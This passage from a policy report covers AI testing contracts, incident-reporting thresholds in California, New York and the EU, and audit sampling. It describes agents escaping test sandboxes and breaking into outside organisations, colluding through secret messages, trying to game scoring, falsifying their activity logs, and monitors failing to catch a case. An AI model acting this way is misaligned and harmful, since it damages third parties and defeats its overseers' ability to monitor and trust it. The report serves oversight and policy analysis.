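AISI also started its test on 25 July, two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations and while Anthropic was investigating an incident involving Mythos 5. A developer that halts tests of a model for safety reasons should have to tell every outside tester of that model the same day. Even a notice without an explanation might have led AISI to postpone its test.

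### Anthropic's four practices as contract terms

In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It then resumed outside cyber tests and said it was also following those practices. The table presents the four main ones as contract terms, with invented wording, owners and proof.

| Practice | Contract term | Owner | Proof of compliance |
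|---|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation before each evaluation | The environment connects only to the model's own interface. Any internet access needs both parties' written approval, which expires when the evaluation ends. | Tester's head of infrastructure | Time-stamped connection check, and a report on the model's supervised attempt to escape |
| Check that tasks can be solved | No task runs until someone has shown that it has a solution within scope, in the environment as installed. | Tester's task author | A recorded solution, repeated after any change |
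| Write the scope as instructions | Both parties sign one scope sheet. The prompt gives its targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions. | Developer's evaluation lead | The signed sheet and the exact prompt, stored with every run |
| Monitor live, with power to stop | A monitor that has the scope sheet ends any run that breaches it and alerts a person. Either party may stop all runs without the other's consent. | Tester's duty responder | Alert logs, and a timed drill with a planted breach |

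Checking isolation would have done the most to prevent the Irregular incidents. It would not catch every weakness, since OpenAI's agents escaped their environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to have the tested model try to escape before the main evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access.

Checking that tasks are solvable matters because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another one, as happened in at least two of Anthropic's incidents. But the check is only a partial remedy, because in some of AISI's runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

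Anthropic wants prompts to use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording may be false, and a model that takes it as true has a reason to treat every real system it reaches as part of the simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents, adding clues that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Mythos 5 mostly continued until researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Better wording therefore helps with some models but can't replace isolation.

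The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have given live monitoring plenty of time to work. Irregular has objected that nearly everything looks suspicious in a hacking test, so ordinary monitoring tools flag legitimate actions. This is a real difficulty when a test needs the internet, but in a sealed environment the monitor can follow a much simpler rule and treat any outside connection as a breach, whatever the model is doing with it.

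Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The evidence required by the contract should therefore include network records, which don't depend on the model's own account.

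### What the contract cannot enforce

Most of the proof in the table comes from the tester, whose compliance is being checked. A tester could run the connection check and change the environment an hour later. The developer could ask for unannounced inspections, but a small testing company whose customers compete with each other may reasonably refuse to let one of them inspect a shared system.

The developer's strongest remedy is to cut off access. When the model runs through the developer's own interface, the developer can end a test in minutes without proving a breach of contract. A claim for damages would take far longer and may not be available against AISI, which tests models as a public body.

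The organisations that the models broke into have the weakest position because they had signed no agreement. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October, including notifying such organisations and sharing timelines with their responders. It advises companies to review the notice, cooperation and indemnity terms in their contracts accordingly. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security executive, objects that the guidance is written for the organisations that train and test agents and offers little to the people those agents harm. Developers and testers could help the affected organisations by agreeing beforehand who will notify them, within how many hours, and who will pay for repairs.

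### Stricter terms, independence and speed

If checking that the test environment is isolated and the tasks are solvable takes a full day, it would add half to the length of a 48-hour test and a third to a 72-hour one. Testers can reuse much of the work on the environment, but they have to repeat the escape test with each new model. If the release date doesn't move, testers lose a day of testing, so the testing period should start only after the checks are complete, as with the hospital's two-day review.

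Isolation also makes tests less realistic. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has cut off the internet for every model it tests until it has a new containment process. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Stored copies of common tools would restore some realism, and AISI is building finer network controls for the same reason.

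Independence is harder to protect, because a developer with the power to stop unsafe tests could also use it to stop tests that produce embarrassing results. The developer also chooses who gets access. ITPro reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Whatever the reason, other testers may conclude that their access is at the developer's discretion and could be withdrawn.

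Under the generous terms of its investigation of the Anthropic incidents, METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. In October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that this raised questions about independent oversight. Such access helps reviewers find more but makes them more dependent on the developer's goodwill.

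Stricter terms are still worthwhile because the duties in the table concern how a test is run, not its results. The contract should limit the developer's power to stop a test to breaches of the signed scope sheet and other stated safety reasons. The developer would have to give its reason in writing within a day and let the test resume once the fault was fixed. The tester would keep its own copy of the logs and could publish that the developer had stopped the test, even if the details had to stay confidential.

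## Incident thresholds in law and company policy, 2025–2026

California officials concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to them. Lawmakers had set the reporting threshold in 2025, before anyone had publicly confirmed a case of AI agents breaking into another company's systems on their own.

### What a threshold has to settle

The hardest choice in setting an incident threshold is whether to require actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, uses a working definition that includes both harmful events and near misses. It notes that there was no generally accepted definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A rule that requires harm is easier to apply, because people can check whether someone was injured. But the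 government then learns of a danger only after it has hurt someone, and it would probably have heard about a disaster without the rule.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to cover models that a company uses only internally. A rule that applied only after public release would not cover much of what went wrong in 2026, when agents broke into outside systems during tests.

The reporting deadline depends on when the period starts as well as how long it lasts. It could start at the first alert, when the company confirms what happened, or when its lawyers decide that the event meets the legal definition. These moments may be weeks apart.

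Finally, someone has to receive the report. A regulator can use it to improve the rules, but the affected organisation also needs to know, usually sooner.

### California's four kinds of incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The table paraphrases them from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

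| What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

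A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

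The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A thief could steal the weights of a very dangerous model without triggering either deadline, as long as nobody had been hurt.

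An incident report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item shows that the reporting duty extends to models the public has never used. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to outsiders, but uses the term mainly to determine when developers must publish information about a model.

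The law requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and encourages them for smaller models. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told state lawmakers in August that one of the models involved in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. She suggested reconsidering the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

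### Why officials did not count the Hugging Face breach

At the same hearing, on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He told lawmakers that they knew of the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosures rather than required reports.

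Snow did not go through the four categories. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That statement does not identify which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tried to work out whether the incident had to be reported, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the categories of reportable incident require harm that did not occur, which left only deception. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test's purpose probably did not rule out this category, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The hardest thing to show was that the incident demonstrated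 a materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Evidence published after the hearing strengthens the case for deception. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The argument about catastrophic risk is also closer than the officials' answer suggests. SB 53's definition expressly includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both. Lawyers could still reasonably disagree about how much a break-in that caused fairly little financial damage reveals about the chance of one that causes a billion dollars' worth.

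OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings and that he could not give a categorical classification while the investigation continued.

Some supporters of SB 53 may have expected it to make companies report more kinds of incidents. A press release from the bill's author, California State Senator Scott Wiener, listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control among the incidents companies would have to report. But according to the San Francisco Public Press, last-minute amendments had narrowed which incidents were reportable, and Wiener later seemed unfamiliar with significant changes to his own bill.

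Wiener believes SB 1047, his stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He may be right, but he said so while running for Congress on his AI safety record.

*OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that on 22 August the company asked for the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Monitoring could help find incidents, but it would not make another Hugging Face breach clearly reportable unless lawmakers also changed the harm requirements.

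### New York adopts California's definition

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had a broader threshold. An incident was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and examples included a model escaping or acting without a user's request. A spokesman for the bill's Senate author told the San Francisco Public Press that the definition could include events that had not yet led to harm.

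Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the original article. Arnold and Llerena report that New York, California and Illinois now define a critical safety incident identically. New York's original definition would probably have covered the breach, but California's officials think the shared definition does not.

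New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The shorter deadline may not produce earlier reports. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote before the legislature passed the amendments that the 72 hours would run from the company's determination that an incident had occurred. If a company takes 30 days to decide, its report would be due on day 33, later than under California's rule if the company discovered the incident on the first day.

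### What OpenAI told the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

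The EU AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show how they comply. The code allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Fortune (2026) gives only the 15-day limit and the two-day limit for the most severe incidents.

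The five-day category fits the Hugging Face breach better than anything in the act's own definition. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July if the category applied. The breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and an unreleased model. The act's duties concern models on the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to the unreleased model.

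OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fortune reports that the Commission also confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about a separate incident involving a German wiki, but would not say when. The contents of both reports remain unknown, and a company may notify a regulator as a precaution without accepting that it was required to.

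### The breach and a near miss under each rule

The next table compares the breach with an invented near miss, in which the same agents behave the same way but a network filter stops them before they reach Hugging Face. "Official" marks a public authority's stated position, and "reading" marks an interpretation of the rules.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Official: below the threshold. Reading: arguable as deception | Reading: the same answer |
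| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Reading: the same as California, but the law was not yet in effect | Reading: the same answer |
| New York, RAISE Act before amendment | Reading: reportable | Reading: probably reportable, since the Senate author's office said harm was unnecessary |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | OpenAI notified the authorities. Reading: probably due within five days, if the unreleased model is covered | Reading: no incident report due |
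| The hospital's invented threshold | Escalate within 15 minutes | Escalate within 15 minutes |

California's rule treats both events the same because nobody was injured in either, and the deception category doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. Under the state's current interpretation, a developer whose agents broke into a hundred companies would not have to report the break-ins if they injured nobody and did little damage. The outcome matters much more under EU rules, so a developer might have no incidents to report despite a great many escape attempts if a good filter blocked them.

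### The cost of a vague clock

One of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September.

Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, while the second depended on what the company did with information it already had. None of the American or European reporting rules was clearly written for this case, but their deadlines can be applied to it for comparison.

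| Clock | Latest notice |
|---|---|
| 15 days from the access itself | 3 July |
| 72 hours from discovery | 14 August |
| 15 days from discovery | 26 August |
| 72 hours from the company's determination that the event qualifies | Depends on when the company decides |

A deadline that runs from the access itself is unfair, because it would have expired before OpenAI knew about it. If the deadline runs from a formal determination, a company can postpone it by continuing to investigate. Starting from "discovery" is a reasonable compromise, but only if the rule defines the term, because OpenAI could have discovered an unusual connection, a successful login and a legal breach on three different days.

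Investigators may have needed part of the 30 days to confirm which portal the agent had reached and what it had seen. But the Australian government could have helped answer those questions from its own records, and it could not protect the portal against a problem it didn't know about.

Even a prompt report under SB 53 would not have solved this, because the law doesn't require anyone to tell the affected organisation. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. These reports are exempt from public records requests. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027, but these would come too late for an organisation that needs to change its passwords quickly.

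### OpenAI's promise to disclose more

Companies can promise to disclose incidents that the law doesn't cover, as OpenAI did in September 2026 after outsiders revealed that agents had taken over a wiki. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

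OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It promised to publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Such a framework is most useful if it covers incidents that embarrass the company but cause little damage, since the company would be most tempted to keep these quiet. It should also set separate deadlines for telling the affected organisation and the public, because a public announcement can expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

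Voluntary disclosure can be more informative than a legally required report. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably help the state more than a report under SB 53. OpenAI's August 2026 report gave a detailed chronology, while the law requires only a short statement. But the company chose the timing and what to leave out.

Four days after the wiki announcement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development required "more than voluntary commitments" (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Congress has since been considering a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would combine federal incident reporting with other duties and override some state law.

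### Would stricter duties make companies less candid?

In a GovAI policy brief, Zaheed Kara proposes requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Kara also wants governments to try safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting early and honestly.

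A common worry about mandatory reporting, with some basis, is that companies will stop looking for problems or describe them in ways that keep them below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. After OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded its records. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a duty triggered by a risk assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment.

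A rough calculation shows how a safe harbour could affect reporting. Suppose that reporting a near miss costs a developer $2 million in legal work and lost business, and that the fine for hiding one is $10 million. If a hidden incident is exposed, the developer pays both. If *R* is the cost of reporting, *F* is the fine and *q* is the chance of exposure, the expected cost of hiding is *q*(*R* + *F*). A developer that cares only about money will therefore report when *q* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *F*), which here is about 17%.

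A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $500,000 would lower this figure to about 5%, as would raising the fine for concealment to $40 million. But a larger fine gives a company that hasn't searched its records no reason to start, because it can't conceal an incident it doesn't know about. The fine may even make searching seem riskier, whereas the safe harbour makes it cheaper to report anything the company finds.

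Anthropic voluntarily searched its old test runs and later corrected its own count, which is the kind of behaviour a law should encourage. If a law punished developers for every incident they found, Anthropic would have been worse off than a competitor that never looked.

A safe harbour should protect the act of reporting without excusing everything in the report. Otherwise, a company could ignore warnings for weeks, file a notice on the day of the breach and claim immunity. The protection could cover honest mistakes and near misses, while regulators could still punish concealment and injured organisations could still seek compensation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, suggests adding a financial incentive, in which firms that join a voluntary scheme would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

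Another problem with near-miss reports is their volume. In the earlier invented example, a developer's monitors caught four serious cases a week, or 208 a year. A small state office would learn little from 208 urgent letters a year from each company. Arnold and Llerena recommend that companies report many events periodically and be allowed to combine and anonymise them. Developers could send monthly reports of models' attempts to leave a test environment and report any successful escape immediately.

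### Who controls the investigation

The review of the Hugging Face breach strengthens Kara's case for independent investigations. OpenAI chose the outside reviewers and agreed with them that they would not assess its response. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar complained that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for public release. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation either, so they would not have solved this problem.

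Compulsory investigations could make employees more guarded, especially if they expect their words to reach a prosecutor. Separating the people who study causes from those who impose penalties might help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers a related choice, whether to send reports to a regulator or to a government agency with no regulatory role. The non-regulatory agency is probably better for near misses, where the government mainly wants to learn, but a regulator should hear about serious breaches.

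Two of Kara's less prominent proposals would help investigators by making agents easier to trace to their developers and setting rules on which data developers must keep. Nobody connected the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents until four days after it became public. OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage, but another company in a hurry might not.

Kara also recommends that developers produce plans to fix failures, that someone check the fixes, and that the industry share the lessons. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but the details of how they use it are unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Discouragingly, when the same fault in Irregular's tests affected four developers in the summer of 2026, the others seem to have learned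 of it only through Anthropic's review.

### An internal trigger below the legal one

An engineer who sees an agent connect to an unknown website can't be expected to decide on the spot whether this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Even lawyers who have studied the phrase for weeks disagree about it, so a company should give its staff a lower threshold based on events they can observe.

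A developer's list of reportable incidents could include any attempt by a model to act outside its assigned scope, any sign that it altered logs or hid its actions, any unexplained copy of its weights, and any unexplained outside connection. Staff would report these even if the attempt failed or the model was being tested. The legal team would decide later what the company had to report to which government.

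The invented rule below starts every clock at the first alert. Danger to life would go to the emergency services immediately.

| Time since first alert | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Duty responder | Record the model, the evidence and the systems it may have reached, and preserve the logs |
| 24 hours | Incident lead | Warn any outside organisation the model may have reached |
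| 48 hours | Legal team | Send a provisional notice wherever a duty may apply, or write down why none does |
| 15 days | Incident lead and legal team | Correct the notice and add what the investigation has found |

The 48-hour limit matches the shortest deadline in the EU's code and is a day shorter than New York's. A provisional notice may turn out to be wrong, but SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more. In the Medicare case, if OpenAI's discovery on 11 August was also the first alert, this rule would have produced a warning by 12 August, 29 days before the government received one.

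Lawyers may worry that an early notice will read as an admission, but they can state in it what the company knows, what it suspects and what it has not yet confirmed. Berman and Oberfield report that Hochul wanted companies in New York to be able to distinguish in their reports between what they controlled and what others did.

The internal rule also has to protect the person who reports a concern. The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude most people who work for AI companies and cover only the same four kinds of incident. An employee who reports a near miss to the state may therefore have no protection under that law, even if the report is accurate. A company can promise not to penalise anyone who uses the internal trigger in good faith, even if its legal team later decides that no law required a report.

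Some of these warnings will be false alarms, and outside organisations will spend time checking systems that no agent entered. A developer that sends dozens of false alarms should improve its monitors before it considers raising the threshold. The written reasons for not notifying a government are worth keeping even when the decision was obvious, because without them an auditor can't tell a careful decision from a forgotten alert.

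## Audit routines: from internal checks to outside auditors, 2020–2026

A legal team's written reasons for not reporting an incident are useful only if someone later checks them against the logs. That is an auditor's job, and in 2020 few AI companies had an established way of doing it. Most published audits of AI came from journalists and academics, who tested products after release and could often see only the systems' outputs.

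Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that companies also audit their own systems before launch. Employees can read the training data and question the engineers, so they may find problems that outsiders would miss. The paper describes the audit process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and divides it into five stages.

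| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | The auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment, and the product team's requirements and stated principles |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, through interviews and old records | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, interview findings and a first list of possible failures |
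| Artifact collection | Check that the expected paperwork exists | The auditors' checklist, and the product team's model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to do | A repair plan written with the engineers, a file of the system's design history and a summary report |

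The design history file, which comes from the medical device industry, should let someone reconstruct the main decisions long after the people who made them have left. At the invented hospital, an auditor at the collection stage would ask for the scope list for version 4.2 and find out early if the only list described an older version.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage shows that this apparently harmless product would exclude people who express happiness differently, including some autistic people. The other is a tool for detecting child abuse, where a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The audit might lead the company to cancel this tool.

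These examples illustrate the method but are not evidence that it works. Raji and colleagues do not address how a company should choose which systems to audit, and they acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine.

### AstraZeneca tries to decide what counts as AI

In late 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside firm to audit its use of AI. It had published ethical principles for AI a year earlier and wanted to know how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

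Staff at AstraZeneca disagreed about which systems the company's AI principles covered. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians replied that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. The company settled for a list of examples, which excluded ordinary statistical tests used in data analysis but included automated tests that assigned patients to groups in clinical trials.

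The examples helped people decide about one system at a time but did not produce an inventory of the company's AI. The auditors therefore relied on the business to choose which projects they would examine closely, and a department could have left out a weak project.

AstraZeneca's departments also worked independently and understood risk differently. Researchers tended to think of it in terms of patients, and commercial staff in terms of money and contracts. Suppliers' systems were even harder to audit. When the auditors asked about the training data for one of them, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." A buyer can pass on a right to audit its supplier only if it has negotiated one.

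The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of people's time. The auditors relied on interviews and sample documents and did not test any models. One employee said they couldn't see what this had to do with AI. Even so, the approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures for following them. Some staff worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. When the auditors arrived, staff in some parts of the company had still not heard of the document that explained the principles.

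AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable findings. The study describes how the audit went but does not measure whether AstraZeneca's AI systems became safer or fairer.

### Whether a rule exists, whether people follow it and whether it works

AstraZeneca's auditors could establish that the company had rules and learn something about whether people followed them, but they could not establish that the rules worked. An auditor needs different evidence for each of these three findings, as the hospital's scope rule shows.

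| Check | Evidence at the hospital | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | A dated scope list with a named owner | Nobody looks at the list |
| Staff follow it | The agent's logged actions match the list, and every mismatch led to an alert and a decision | The logs are incomplete, or the list allows too much |
| It works | In a drill with a planted pharmacy record, the agent leaves the record alone, or an alert goes out and the duty responder suspends it | The drill covers only failures that somebody has thought of |

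Companies have an incentive to stop at the first check because it is cheap and they usually pass it. An auditor who read only the policies and compliance figures of Ontario's hospitals would have found nothing wrong with their use of the surgical checklist.

The third check takes the most resources and is the easiest to put off. It is also the only one that could have shown, before 20 September, that OpenAI's automatic shutdown would fail when a real alert arrived.

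### How many records an auditor has to read

Checking whether people followed a rule usually means reading a sample of records, but a small sample can reveal little about rare failures. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests after the Hugging Face breach, it first counted six runs out of 141,006 that involved unauthorised access to real organisations.

If an auditor reads a random fraction *f* of the runs, the chance that the sample omits any particular bad run is 1 − *f*. The chance that it omits all six bad runs is very close to (1 − *f*)⁶, so the chance that it includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶.

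| Share of runs in the sample | Runs to read | Chance of including at least one bad run | Chance of including all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Practically none |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | One in a million |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 126,905 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

An auditor would have to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad run. One bad run might be enough to start a wider search, but it would give a poor picture of the problem. Four of the six bad runs affected the same organisation, so a 50% sample would have only about a 23% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

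Auditors also have to recognise a bad run when they read it. If they spot four out of five of the bad runs they read, the chance of finding any in a 10% sample falls from 47% to 39%.

Auditors can do much better by choosing records that look risky. Suppose they use network records to find the 2,000 runs that connected to an outside address, and five of the six bad runs are among them. Reading those 2,000 would turn up all five, whereas a random sample of 2,000 would have about an 8% chance of including any bad run.

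A random sample of 1,000 from the remaining 139,006 runs would then have less than a 1% chance of including the sixth one. Choosing runs by risk finds the problems the auditor already suspects, so it makes sense to keep part of the budget for random checks, as long as nobody treats a clean random sample as proof that the remaining runs have no problems.

Auditors cannot sample records that are missing from their list, however high the sampling rate. Anthropic's search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a seventh bad run, and AstraZeneca's auditors had no complete list of systems to sample from. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the company's list with records that the people who compiled it did not control, such as computing bills or the outside tester's invoices.

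Automated review makes it possible to read everything, and Anthropic later used it to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. But a model that misjudges one kind of evidence, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with the Mythos 5 incident, may misjudge every example of it.

Planting known bad runs among the others gives a rough estimate of how many an automated reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 78% to 97%. That estimate applies to failures like the planted ones, and the reviewer could do far worse on a new kind.

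### What Anthropic's pre-release audits missed

Anthropic audits its models' behaviour before releasing them, but it admitted in September 2026 that these audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as its incidents showed. The company appears to have followed its audit procedure, but the procedure fell short of its purpose. A list of policies or a record of completed tests would not have revealed this.

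The tests had found milder forms of the same behaviour. In a simulated business, one Claude model justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. Another searched for users' credentials. Anthropic had reported both in its system cards, so its auditors knew that the models sometimes rationalised their actions and took reckless steps to finish a task, but they had not learned how far a model would go.

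Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. It built one afterwards. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic says it is difficult to tell how concerning the 30% figure is. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so they might behave better with real systems. They might also behave worse in a situation Anthropic has not yet imagined. No outside standard sets a limit that an auditor could apply.

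The company also looked in its training for what caused the tendency towards biased reasoning and could not find a single cause, although the tendency had become less common in recent models. Without a known cause, an auditor can confirm that a test result has improved but has less reason to expect the improvement to carry over to other situations.

Anthropic has added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release audits. This is worthwhile, but tests added after each incident cover failures that have already happened and may miss new ones. Outside auditors could help by writing some of the scenarios and keeping them from the developer until the test begins.

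### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside reviewers had examined OpenAI's safety evidence before the Hugging Face breach. In 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But METR was relying on the company's own answers, whereas the investigation of the breach gave outsiders much more to examine.

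Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that this was outside their task.

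In the review, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. A common earlier account, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they were trying to steal the test answers.

Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries. METR found no sign of larger changes but could not rule them out. This is another reason to keep network records and to store them on a system the agents cannot alter.

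#### What the agreement excluded

OpenAI set the formal review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The review therefore left out the agents' unauthorised communication in May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The agreed scope of METR's review mattered more than its dates. OpenAI's responders received a warning on 27 June, within the formal period, but METR had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs. METR also did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have acted worse in other circumstances.

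OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many individual transcripts had gaps. Other auditors could use the same check to test whether a company has handed over the right records before drawing conclusions from them.

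METR could not read everything itself, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but one overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another described a malicious act too charitably. METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose, but says it could not have done the review in the time available without them. A second reading by another developer's model might have reduced this problem, but it would have meant showing OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor's system.

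#### How independent the reviewers were

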